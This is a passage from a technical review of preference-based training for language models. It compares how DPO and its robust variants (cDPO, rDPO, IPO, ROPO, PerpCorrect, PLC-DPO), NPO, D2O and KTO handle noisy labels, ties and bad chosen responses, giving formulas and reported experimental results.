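More detailed labels don't improve the responses. An annotator can mark both rice-storage answers as bad, but the model still needs a safe answer to learn from. For maths and programming, a verified solution may already exist, and Liu and colleagues rank it above the model's failed attempts. For most other questions, someone has to write a good answer.

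*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project, which aimed to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven experts put questions to three language models and kept the questions that drew at least one unacceptable response. For each one, they then wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or approved an existing one. Pairing these answers with the unacceptable responses gave 5,386 preference pairs, and experts had written the chosen response in 91% of them.

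The work took about a year and produced roughly 320 written or edited answers per expert. Most answers could be paired with two or three rejected responses, so there were more pairs than answers. Even so, the same team would need nearly 50 years to produce as many pairs as the final Olmo 3 dataset contains.

Expert answers also introduce a new cue, because people and models write differently and every rejected response came from a model. By Curci and colleagues' formula, a habit of style that appeared in all the expert-written answers and none of the models' would predict the label 95.5% of the time. A language model corrected the grammar and formatting of the finished answers, which may have hidden some of these habits. Experts could reduce the problem further by editing the rejected response instead of writing a new one, so that the pair differs mainly where the content needed changing.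 But very similar responses can cause likelihood displacement.

To test the data, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without it, and three senior experts compared the models' answers. The experts preferred the model given supervised fine-tuning on the curated answers in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%, with the rest ties or failures by both. Adding the preference pairs made little further difference (28.0% against 20.9%, p = 0.166).

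This was a hard test for the pairs because they made up less than 3% of the preference data and the model had already learned to imitate most of their chosen responses. Both curated models wrote more than twice as much as the original, and longer answers tended to win. But the two curated models' answers were almost equally long on average, so the preference pairs didn't add to the length.

### Do people use ties and scales consistently?

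Annotators could overuse ties to save effort, and some do abstain far more than others. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) examines data from ten people who sorted 2,999 consumer complaints into categories and could decline to answer. Individual response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. As a group, they answered 97.2% of the time on the easiest tenth of complaints and 82.7% on the hardest tenth. Abstention therefore reflected difficulty, but it depended at least as much on the annotator.

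Closely matched models in Chatbot Arena tie more often, which fits the same pattern, although sorting complaints is different from comparing answers. Lee found a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and winning margin. The Rao-Kupper model can account for differences between annotators by giving each one a separate threshold, α. Someone who calls half of all evenly matched pairs a tie has an α of 1.1, compared with 0.2 for someone who calls a tenth of them a tie. Estimating these thresholds requires many labels from each person.

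How much harm overusing the tie option does depends on the loss. If a hurried annotator calls the sky answers a tie, the Rao-Kupper version of DPO will pull their margin towards zero and undo some of what the model has learned from similar pairs. GraphDPO would only lose one comparison. A developer can also ask labellers who report a tie which response they would choose if they had to, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* describes. The dataset then contains both the tie and a conventional label.

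Strength scales have a similar problem, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Developers could handle this as *ResponseRank* handles response times, by ranking each annotator's judgements separately. That wouldn't help if an annotator used the scale differently from day to day. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences, which suggests that some people would also report a strength for a choice they never made. It recommends checking annotators' confidence and consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose.

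Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. The three assessors in Sencar and colleagues' study had helped to develop the framework they were applying, and could answer "tie" or "both fail". Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.142, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the two curated models, whose answers were the most alike, it was 0.036. The assessors differed most in how often they chose "both fail". Although their labels for individual questions were unreliable, all three favoured the same model in each comparison over the full 150 questions.

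## Can the training loss be made to tolerate doubtful labels?

When a dataset records neither ties nor degrees of preference, a developer can still change the loss so that wrong or arbitrary labels do less damage. The simplest losses treat every label as equally doubtful. Others estimate which labels are wrong, mostly by checking them against the model being trained.

### One error rate for every label

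Suppose a share e of the labels is flipped at random. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO), which trains on each label and its opposite at once:

−(1 − e) · log σ(m) − e · log σ(−m)

Here m is the implicit reward margin. The gradient has the weight σ(−m) − e, where DPO has σ(−m), so it reaches zero at

m = log( (1 − e) / e )

For a flip rate of 10%, this is about 2.2. Training widens the margin when it is below that value and narrows it when it is above, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

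This makes the model less confident but doesn't undo the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that the cDPO loss, averaged over random flips, still differs from the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their own loss, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

[ −(1 − e) · log σ(m) + e · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

The rDPO loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. But for the same guarantee, rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where e is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

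rDPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m) + e / (1 − 2e), where m is the margin and e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, every label gets 0.125 more weight than in DPO, including the flipped ones. The method therefore depends on correct labels outweighing flipped ones on similar pairs. If the network memorises individual pairs, rDPO is worse than DPO, because its weight never falls below 0.125 however large the margin becomes.

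Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average reward after training was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. But they had first removed all pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so the test included few near-ties.

The flip rate in real data is unknown. Of four rates tried with rDPO on Anthropic's HH dataset, 10% worked best. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses improved by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO. The comparison is a little unfair to cDPO because it used the rate that worked best for rDPO.

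### Why near-ties need a rate of their own

A single error rate suits misclicks but not errors that become more likely as the quality gap shrinks. Annotators pick the worse sky answer 11.9% of the time and the worse birthday message 47.5% of the time. With e set to 10%, cDPO stops at a margin of 2.2 on both pairs, which is about right for the sky answers but 22 times too large for the birthday messages.

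Choosing a better average error rate doesn't solve this. Suppose half the pairs have an error rate of 5% and the other half 45%, for an average of 25%. With that average, cDPO stops at a margin of 1.1 on every pair, although the two error rates correspond to margins of 2.9 and 0.2. Even with many votes per pair, rDPO would increase the margins on the clear pairs without limit and double the margins on the doubtful pairs. If a developer knew that a group of pairs had an error rate of 47.5%, rDPO would need 400 times as much data, because such labels contain almost no information.

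Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair in *When Human Preferences Flip*. A small logistic regression predicts the rate from the lengths, likelihoods and implicit rewards of the two responses, and the team trains it alternately with the language model. The loss is

−log[ (1 − e) · σ(m) + e · σ(−m) ]

If a pair's label has an estimated 0.5 probability of being wrong, its gradient is zero and the pair has no effect on the model. Above 0.5, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite preference.

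This is the right behaviour for a near-tie, but the main experiments hardly test it, because the team removed the UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores before flipping any labels. This cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. With 40% of the remaining labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with this loss had a win rate of 68.5% against the model before preference training, compared with 56.1% when trained with DPO.

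Xu and colleagues also tested their method without adding label flips, using the full training set, including near-ties. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% after DPO, but its answers were no better (its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% after DPO).

### The same target for every pair

IPO, the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, requires no estimate of the flip rate. They trace DPO's runaway margins to its use of log-odds. On that scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO maximises the chance of winning itself, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty for leaving the reference model always keeps some force. On a single pair the loss comes down to

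(m − 1/2)²

which pulls every margin to 0.5. A cDPO developer would have to assume a flip rate of 38% to stop at the same point.

The table shows where each loss would settle if 10% of labels were flipped at random, on top of ordinary disagreement, and cDPO and rDPO used that rate. "Many labels" means that the network averages over many votes on the same pair or on similar ones:

| Loss | One label, either pair | Birthday messages (gap 0.1), many labels | Sky answers (gap 2), many labels |
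|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | 0.08 | 1.42 |
| cDPO | 2.20 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| rDPO | No limit | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

rDPO recovers the true gaps when there are many labels. IPO's margins are on a different scale, but random flips shrink them all by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With only one label, no loss in the table can distinguish the birthday messages from the sky answers. IPO and cDPO only limit how much a model can learn from either label.

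Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial problems, and results with language models are mixed. In the film-review test, IPO's average reward was 0.82, below DPO's. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who propose their own loss in *ROPO*, flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Judged by GPT-4, summaries from an IPO-trained Llama-2-7B beat the dataset's chosen ones 51.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, DPO did better (49.6%, compared with 45.2% for IPO).

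### Discounting and dropping labels that the model contradicts

DPO's extra weight on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round is useful if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. ROPO (robust preference optimization) reduces the weight again when the model strongly disagrees with the label:

4α / (1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m))

With α at 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight is about 1.0 at a margin of zero, 0.59 at −2 and 0.27 at −5. DPO's weights at the same margins are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.99.

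Liang and colleagues alternate this training with filtering. After each round, they drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped prompt, they sample new responses from the model, pair the original responses with these new ones as the rejected responses, and add the lowest-loss pair to the dataset.

The DPO loss is a poor filter for flipped labels when preferences are close. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and people prefer the better response in each pair 60% of the time. To guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. If people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, as with the birthday messages, the probabilities must be within 1 point. The term that ROPO adds to the DPO loss allows an error of up to 50 points. In the Reddit data, 60% of labels were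 flipped in the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, compared with about 34% in the fifth with the highest DPO loss.

The added term does this by treating every majority preference as unanimous. At its optimum, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the better birthday message being preferred, even though only 52.5% of people prefer it. ROPO's weight is also close to its maximum at a margin of zero, which is where a near-tie should be. The method is therefore built to resist flipped labels on clear pairs, but it could make the model more overconfident about near-ties.

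The method resisted random flips better than DPO. On the Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 79.0% without added flips to 75.8% with 40%, while with DPO it fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, the new loss helped more than filtering, which Liang and colleagues consider the most effective part of the method. The loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding resampling lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Without added flips, the new loss alone lowered the win rate by 1.4 points. The team acknowledges that a fixed 20% will be too much for some datasets and too little for others.

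### Reversing labels with the help of verified pairs

A model learns nothing from a dropped pair, but reversing a flipped label makes it as informative as a correct one. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, by Kong, Xu and colleagues, introduces PerpCorrect, which uses a second model to find labels to reverse. This second model is first trained on about 50 pairs that people have checked.

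The method uses perplexity, which is low when a model considers a text likely. For each pair, it computes

log perplexity(chosen) − log perplexity(rejected)

Before the second model has learned any preferences, this difference is centred on zero for both correct and flipped labels. After DPO on the verified pairs, it tends to be negative for correct labels and positive for flipped ones. Kong and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the values. They add the most clearly correct pairs to the second model's training data, reverse the labels of the most clearly flipped pairs and add those too, and repeat until the curves separate. They then reverse every label beyond the point where the curves cross and train the main model on the result.

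The next table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly after the team had flipped 40% of the training labels:

| Dataset and model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, Llama-2-7B | 53.2% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| OpenAssistant, Phi-2 | 52.4% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 68.5% |

Golden HH is a version of HH with better chosen responses, so the two responses in each pair are unusually easy to tell apart. On the harder OpenAssistant data, only PerpCorrect did clearly better than chance. With Llama on Golden HH, accuracy rose from 81.4% with 10 verified pairs to 95.4% with 50, but only to 96.0% with 200.

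Near-ties would fall where the two curves overlap. PerpCorrect has to keep or reverse each label, so it would replace one arbitrary label on the birthday messages with another. It also takes a lot of compute, because the second model is as large as the first and needs repeated training.

### Clean, flipped or tied: PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction), which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, adds a third option for ties and needs neither verified pairs nor a second model. Each training step begins by computing the implicit reward margin m of every pair in the batch, as DPO does anyway. The method then standardises the margin:

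z = (m − average margin) / (standard deviation of the margins)

The average and standard deviation are running estimates that follow the margins as training proceeds. The standardised margin z gives each pair three scores:

clean: z / 0.55

flipped: −z / 0.55

tied: −|z| / 1.15

The method adds a fixed starting value to each score, then converts the three scores into weights that add up to one. With equal starting values, a pair with z = 1 gets weights of 91% for clean, 2% for flipped and 6% for tied. At z = −1, the clean and flipped weights swap, and at z = 0, all three weights are one third.

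The loss for the clean state is the DPO loss, −log σ(m), and the loss for the flipped state is the DPO loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−m). The loss for the tied state is log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when the margin m is zero. The corrected loss is the average of the three, using the weights above. The weights are treated as constants in the gradient, so training can't lower the loss by changing how the model classifies a pair.

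The margins carry little information about the labels at the start of training, so the first 7% of steps use ordinary DPO. The corrected loss then phases in, up to a maximum share of 85%. Its share also depends on how unequal the three weights are, and a pair whose weights are all equal gets the ordinary DPO loss. With equal starting values, these are exactly the pairs with the highest tied weight.

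Standardising the margin causes another problem for ties. A z of zero means the margin is average, and in a model that has learned most of its labels, the average is well above zero. Suppose the average margin is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1. A near-tied pair with a margin of 0.5 then has a z of −1 and counts as 91% flipped, even though the model ranks it as labelled.

### How well PLC-DPO works

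Cho and colleagues compared six robust methods in 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. In each one, a Skywork reward model compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the same data. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of the time on average, and the next best method 55.5%. The paper calls that method rDPO, but its list of baselines credits the name to a DPO variant that adjusts for length, so it may not be the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. Average win rates against DPO, in percent:

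| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO's main strength is that it never fails badly on a whole dataset. It was only slightly ahead of ROPO on UltraFeedback and was behind "rDPO" on HH-Golden. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which have relatively clean labels, it did about as well as DPO. It lost to DPO in eight of the 57 combinations, all eight with Qwen2.5-7B on these two datasets. Its worst result was 41.2% on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts.

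PLC-DPO's measured win rate also depends on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on the Vicuna benchmark with the Skywork model as judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, it was 56.8% on a sample of the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% on Vicuna.

To test the tied state, the team replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with randomly labelled pairs whose responses had equal scores. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. The win rate of RE-PO, which can only keep or reverse a preference, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. DPO trained on the same ties, so PLC-DPO's growing lead may reflect a decline in DPO rather than PLC-DPO being unaffected by them. The test left out ROPO, the closest rival on this dataset.

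PLC-DPO seems to handle ties mostly without the tied state. When Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to the dataset with 30% ties, the tied weight averaged 0.094 on the ties and 0.084 on the other pairs. The flipped weight differed more, averaging 0.194 on the ties and 0.127 on the other pairs, as expected if below-average margins count as evidence of a flip. A higher flipped weight still helps on ties because it cancels part of the push towards an arbitrary label. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 points for removing the flipped state.

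Human disagreement had a similarly small effect on the tied weight. In MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, this weight averaged 0.081 when annotators agreed, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when a tie was the most common answer. With more than 10,000 pairs, the trend is statistically clear, but even in the last group about 90% of the weight went to the clean and flipped states.

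### When the model's own margin decides

Suppose an expert prefers a clumsy but correct proof to a fluent one with a hidden error, and the model can't yet find the error. The model gives the fluent proof the higher implicit reward, so the margin is negative, just as it would be if the label were flipped. ROPO gives the pair less weight and may drop it. PLC-DPO may train the model to prefer the wrong proof. Any method that judges labels by the model's own margin can therefore discard what the model has yet to learn. Selective DPO shows this risk, since it also drops pairs that models find hard and it roughly halved Mistral-7B's score on school maths problems.

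PerpCorrect is less prone to this problem because its second model starts from 50 pairs whose labels people have checked, although so few pairs can't cover every subject. cDPO, rDPO and IPO don't have the problem because they apply the same rule to every label.

Cho and colleagues ran several checks for self-confirmation, in which the model's early mistakes would lead it to reverse correct labels and so reinforce those mistakes. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, a flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than an unflipped one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed this figure (73.4%), and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction, so the early margins, which are the least reliable, had little influence.

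The team also compared the flipped weight with the output of a separate reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and a pair with a disputed label had a higher flipped weight than one with an undisputed label 77.9% of the time. However, this reward model comes from the same Skywork series as the judge in the main experiments. If the reward model and the trained model both favour longer answers, for example, they will agree even when both are wrong.

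These checks make a runaway feedback loop unlikely, but they don't show that the method leaves difficult, correct labels alone. Another of the team's tests is less reassuring. When they flipped labels on what they call hard pairs, the flipped weight pointed the wrong way at low error rates:

| Share of labels flipped | Flipped weight, flipped pairs | Flipped weight, other pairs | Flipped pair has the higher weight |
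|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 29.3% |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 36.8% |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 49.3% |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 59.2% |

At a flip rate of 5%, the method mostly left the flipped labels in place and applied more of its correction to the unflipped ones. Cho and colleagues caution that some of the unflipped pairs already had wrong or doubtful labels, so the weights can't be used to measure accuracy. A more direct test, which they don't report, would take maths problems that the model still gets wrong, use verified solutions as the chosen responses, and count how many of those labels the method reverses.

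### Correct labels on bad responses

None of these losses helps when the label is right but the chosen response is bad, as in the pair about storing cooked rice. Cho and colleagues saw a similar problem with the original HH data. Every method they tried eventually made the model worse, because the training responses were worse than what the model could already write. PLC-DPO took the longest to decline. Its win rate on HH prompts was 87.8% about 45% of the way through training, compared with 62.0–73.8% for the other methods, and then fell.

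## Can a model be aligned from rejected responses alone?

When the chosen response is bad, a developer can discard it and train the model to avoid the rejected one. In the pair about cooked rice, the advice to keep the rice on the counter for months is dangerous whatever the other answer recommends. Duan and colleagues proposed this method for safety training. They argue that people notice harmful answers more readily than they recognise ideal ones, and that a model that already follows instructions doesn't need human examples of helpfulness. A good chosen response also has to be free of every kind of harm, whereas one kind is enough to make a response worth rejecting.

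The argument for training on rejected responses alone requires those responses to be bad. If both birthday messages are good and a developer drops the chosen one, training will make the other one less likely. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only responses that annotators had labelled unsafe, which meant judging each response on its own instead of comparing two. Their method therefore addresses bad chosen responses but doesn't help with near-ties between good ones.

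### Why pushing bad answers down can ruin a model

The simplest way to train on rejected responses is gradient ascent, which repeatedly lowers their log-likelihood. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the third word is rejected. A step of size 1 lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the other two scores by 0.90 and 0.09, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second word's probability fell by about half, although the word never appeared in the training data.

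*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore reduces the gradient from a rejected response once its probability is very low.

Gradient ascent takes steps of about the same size however unlikely the response becomes, and its loss has no minimum. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of 200 invented authors whose biographies it had learned. Forgetting improved briefly, but then the model's general ability fell to zero and it produced gibberish.

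Their alternative, NPO, is the DPO loss without the chosen response:

(2/β) · log( 1 + ( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )^β )

The gradient of negative preference optimization (NPO) is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = (π / π_ref)^β. This weight starts at 1 and, with β at 0.1, drops to 0.013 once the response's log-likelihood has fallen by 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting model grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent.

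NPO still worked best with some positive examples. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies made the model forget them convincingly and keep most of its general ability.

### How D2O works

Duan and colleagues' method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), replaces the human-chosen response with several of the model's own. The model answers each prompt 11 times, each time with a different moral instruction. One instruction asks for an answer suitable for children, and another for the tone of a caring friend. D2O removes the instructions before training, so the model learns to give careful answers without them. The original model generates most of these responses before training, and the partly trained model adds some during training.

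For each of these K responses, the method computes the log-ratio log( π / π_ref ) from DPO's implicit reward. It averages the K log-ratios and contrasts the average with the log-ratio of one human-labelled unsafe response, y⁻:

−log σ( (β/K) · Σ log( π(yᵢ | x) / π_r⁻(yᵢ | x) ) − α · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_r⁺(y⁻ | x) ) )

The sum runs over the self-generated responses y₁ to y_K. The loss can use two different reference models. Training should make the careful answers more likely than they are under π_r⁻, a relatively harmful model such as the one before training. It should also make the unsafe answer less likely than it is even under π_r⁺, a safer model such as the one from the previous round of training. The main experiments used the original model for both, which saves computation, with K = 11 and α = β = 0.1.

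If α equals β and there is one reference model, D2O differs from DPO only in where it averages. Suppose K is 2, and the margins of the two self-generated responses over the unsafe one are 4 and 0. DPO gives the two pairs weights of 0.02 and 0.5, so nearly all the training goes to the second response. D2O uses the average margin of 2 to give both responses the same weight, 0.12. Equal weighting helps if the second response lags because it is harmful, but hurts if it is a good answer the model is slow to learn. At the start of training, every margin is zero and the two losses have the same gradient.

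### The upper-bound theorem

Duan and colleagues present a theorem that D2O's preference model is an upper bound on DPO's. Write z for the margin of a self-generated response over an unsafe one. The theorem states that

σ( average of z ) ≥ average of σ(z)

The proof in Duan and colleagues' appendix relies on Jensen's inequality, which would require the sigmoid to be concave everywhere, but it is concave only for positive z. With margins of 0 and 4, the left side is 0.88 and the right side is 0.74, as the theorem claims. With margins of −4 and 0, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.26, which reverses the inequality. The theorem therefore fails in general, though it holds when the model already ranks every self-generated response above the unsafe one.

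A weaker statement is true. The D2O loss is never higher than the average DPO loss on the same responses, because −log σ(z) is convex. But neither version implies that D2O produces a safer model, since the values of two different losses aren't comparable, so safety has to be tested by experiment.

### The Alpaca results

The main experiments used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model from 2023, and 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two reward models trained on the same dataset scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better) on scales with no natural unit. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers with the original Alpaca's, and ties did not count as wins. In the table, "self-generated" means written with the moral instructions unless stated otherwise:

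| Training | Chosen responses | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Self-generated | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71% | 27.03 |
| DPO | Human-labelled | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43% | 38.61 |
| DPO, full dataset | Human-labelled | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20% | 37.76 |
| DPO without the chosen term | None | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% | not reported |
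| DPO-Semi | Self-generated | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% | 38.64 |
| D2O, no moral instructions | Self-generated | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81% | not reported |
| D2O | Self-generated | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% | 38.66 |

D2O made Alpaca less harmful than DPO did, even when DPO had the full dataset of nearly 300,000 pairs. Alpaca's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't decline. Two students rated answers to 200 questions without knowing which model wrote them, and they also found D2O's the least harmful.

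The D2O model was slightly less helpful than the original model. In one published example, a user asks it to say something mean, and it apologises and offers to talk about what the user is going through.

The fifth row best supports the claim that the human-chosen responses were too noisy to be useful. Deleting them from the DPO loss changed the harmfulness score only from −1.02 to −0.91, and the win rate rose by two points. The resulting loss is the same as NPO's, apart from a constant factor. Duan and colleagues had warned that this loss would cause catastrophic unlearning, but the model evidently didn't collapse, since its helpfulness score was about the same as with ordinary DPO.

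### Did the data or the loss make the difference?

DPO-Semi is ordinary DPO trained on the same responses as D2O. Replacing the human-chosen responses with self-generated ones raised DPO's win rate by 20.0 points, from 32.4% to 52.4%, and switching to the D2O loss added another 9.4 points. The change in data therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. DPO-Semi was also almost exactly as helpful as the original Alpaca, but switching to the D2O loss reduced helpfulness.

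Even the 9.4 points may overstate the effect of the loss. In an appendix, the team tested a version of D2O that averages the K losses instead of the K log-ratios, which amounts to DPO on the same pairs. Its win rate was 58.7%, only three points below D2O's. The results also depended on the settings. With α and β both at 0.15 instead of 0.1, D2O's harmfulness score was −2.25, worse than DPO-Semi's.

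D2O and DPO-Semi trained on about 168,000 responses, while DPO trained on 28,000 for the same prompts. The extra responses don't explain the drop in harmfulness, because D2O was already less harmful than DPO with a single self-generated response per prompt. That version was much less helpful, however, and D2O needed about nine responses per prompt for its best results.

The moral instructions mattered far more. Without them, D2O hardly improved on the original Alpaca and did worse than DPO trained without chosen responses. This is probably because Alpaca's answers without the instructions are often harmful, so making them more likely keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Duan and colleagues describe the unsafe responses as the only human supervision in D2O, but people also wrote the 11 instructions. These give the model information about what a good answer looks like, which chosen responses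 would otherwise provide.

The unsafe responses also contributed. Supervised fine-tuning on the instructed answers alone reduced harmfulness much less than D2O did and lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

### Stronger starting models

Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment on two small models. Qwen2-1.5B started with a score of 5.61, more harmful than Alpaca. D2O lowered this to −3.81, while DPO lowered it only to 4.30. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO, started at −14.93. D2O lowered its score to −15.13, but supervised fine-tuning on the model's own instructed answers lowered it further, to −15.50, and made the model more helpful than D2O did. The human-labelled unsafe responses added little for a model that was already fairly safe.

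Higher-quality chosen responses still helped Phi-3-mini. Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own answers and used GPT-4o to check the quality of the corrections. With these as chosen responses, D2O's helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78 and harmfulness fell slightly. They recommend adding such responses when helpfulness matters.

All of these experiments concern safety, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. The labels on the unsafe responses aren't perfect either, and the team leaves the labels' error rate to future work.

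### Learning from wrong answers in mathematics

Later research supports the weaker claim that bad answers can supply most of the training signal if the model already produces good ones. Training usually goes better, though, with some positive signal as well.

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and the label is rarely in doubt. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times. In one version of the training, they ignored every correct solution and only made the wrong ones less likely. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in one attempt and in 256 attempts:

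| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Wrong solutions, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Training on wrong solutions alone came within a point of PPO and GRPO in first-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, while training on correct ones reduced it. The untrained model could already solve nearly every problem in some of its attempts, so making wrong solutions less likely left more probability for right ones.

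This kind of training is also gentler than gradient ascent on a fixed dataset. The model rarely samples solutions to which it assigns very low probability, so training seldom lowers their probability further, and once the model stops making a mistake, training on that mistake stops too. This doesn't fully protect the model, since *SPS* (2026) reports the squeezing effect in reinforcement learning with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong solutions alone, but not when correct solutions were included at a tenth of the weight.

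In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that started out weak, Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of logic puzzles. It solved 1.5% of them both before training and after training on wrong answers only. Training on correct answers only raised this to 24.8%, and using both raised it to 42.6%. Ruling out a few wrong answers does little for a model that almost never finds the right one, because many other wrong answers remain.

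Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works only where a model is already strong, but their results include a partial exception. They class Llama-3.1-8B as weak at mathematics, yet training it only on wrong answers raised its score on a set of 500 problems from 32.5% to 36.9%, close to the 38.6% it reached with both right and wrong answers.

### Useful parts of a rejected response

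Most wrong answers are partly right. The response that recommends keeping rice on the counter might also explain correctly how to reheat it, and DPO would make that explanation less likely too. *GAW-PO* (2026) estimates whether penalising each token of a rejected response would interfere with learning the chosen one, and adjusts that token's weight accordingly. Its average score over 11 benchmarks was 0.97 points higher than DPO's. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) find that rejected responses already dominate the DPO loss, and they limit the influence of rejected responses to protect the chosen ones.

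Models seem to learn the most from plausible mistakes. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that wrong answers that sound right are far more effective than other wrong answers. During one critical phase of training, an extra negative example improved accuracy up to ten times as much as an extra positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Capable models make such mistakes on their own, but labellers may not recognise them as wrong.

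### Labels without pairs

A developer can also keep both good and bad responses but stop pairing them. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. If r is the implicit reward of a response and z measures how far the model has moved from the reference overall, the losses are

desirable: λ_D · ( 1 − σ(r − z) )

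undesirable: λ_U · ( 1 − σ(z − r) )

In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable labels count. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

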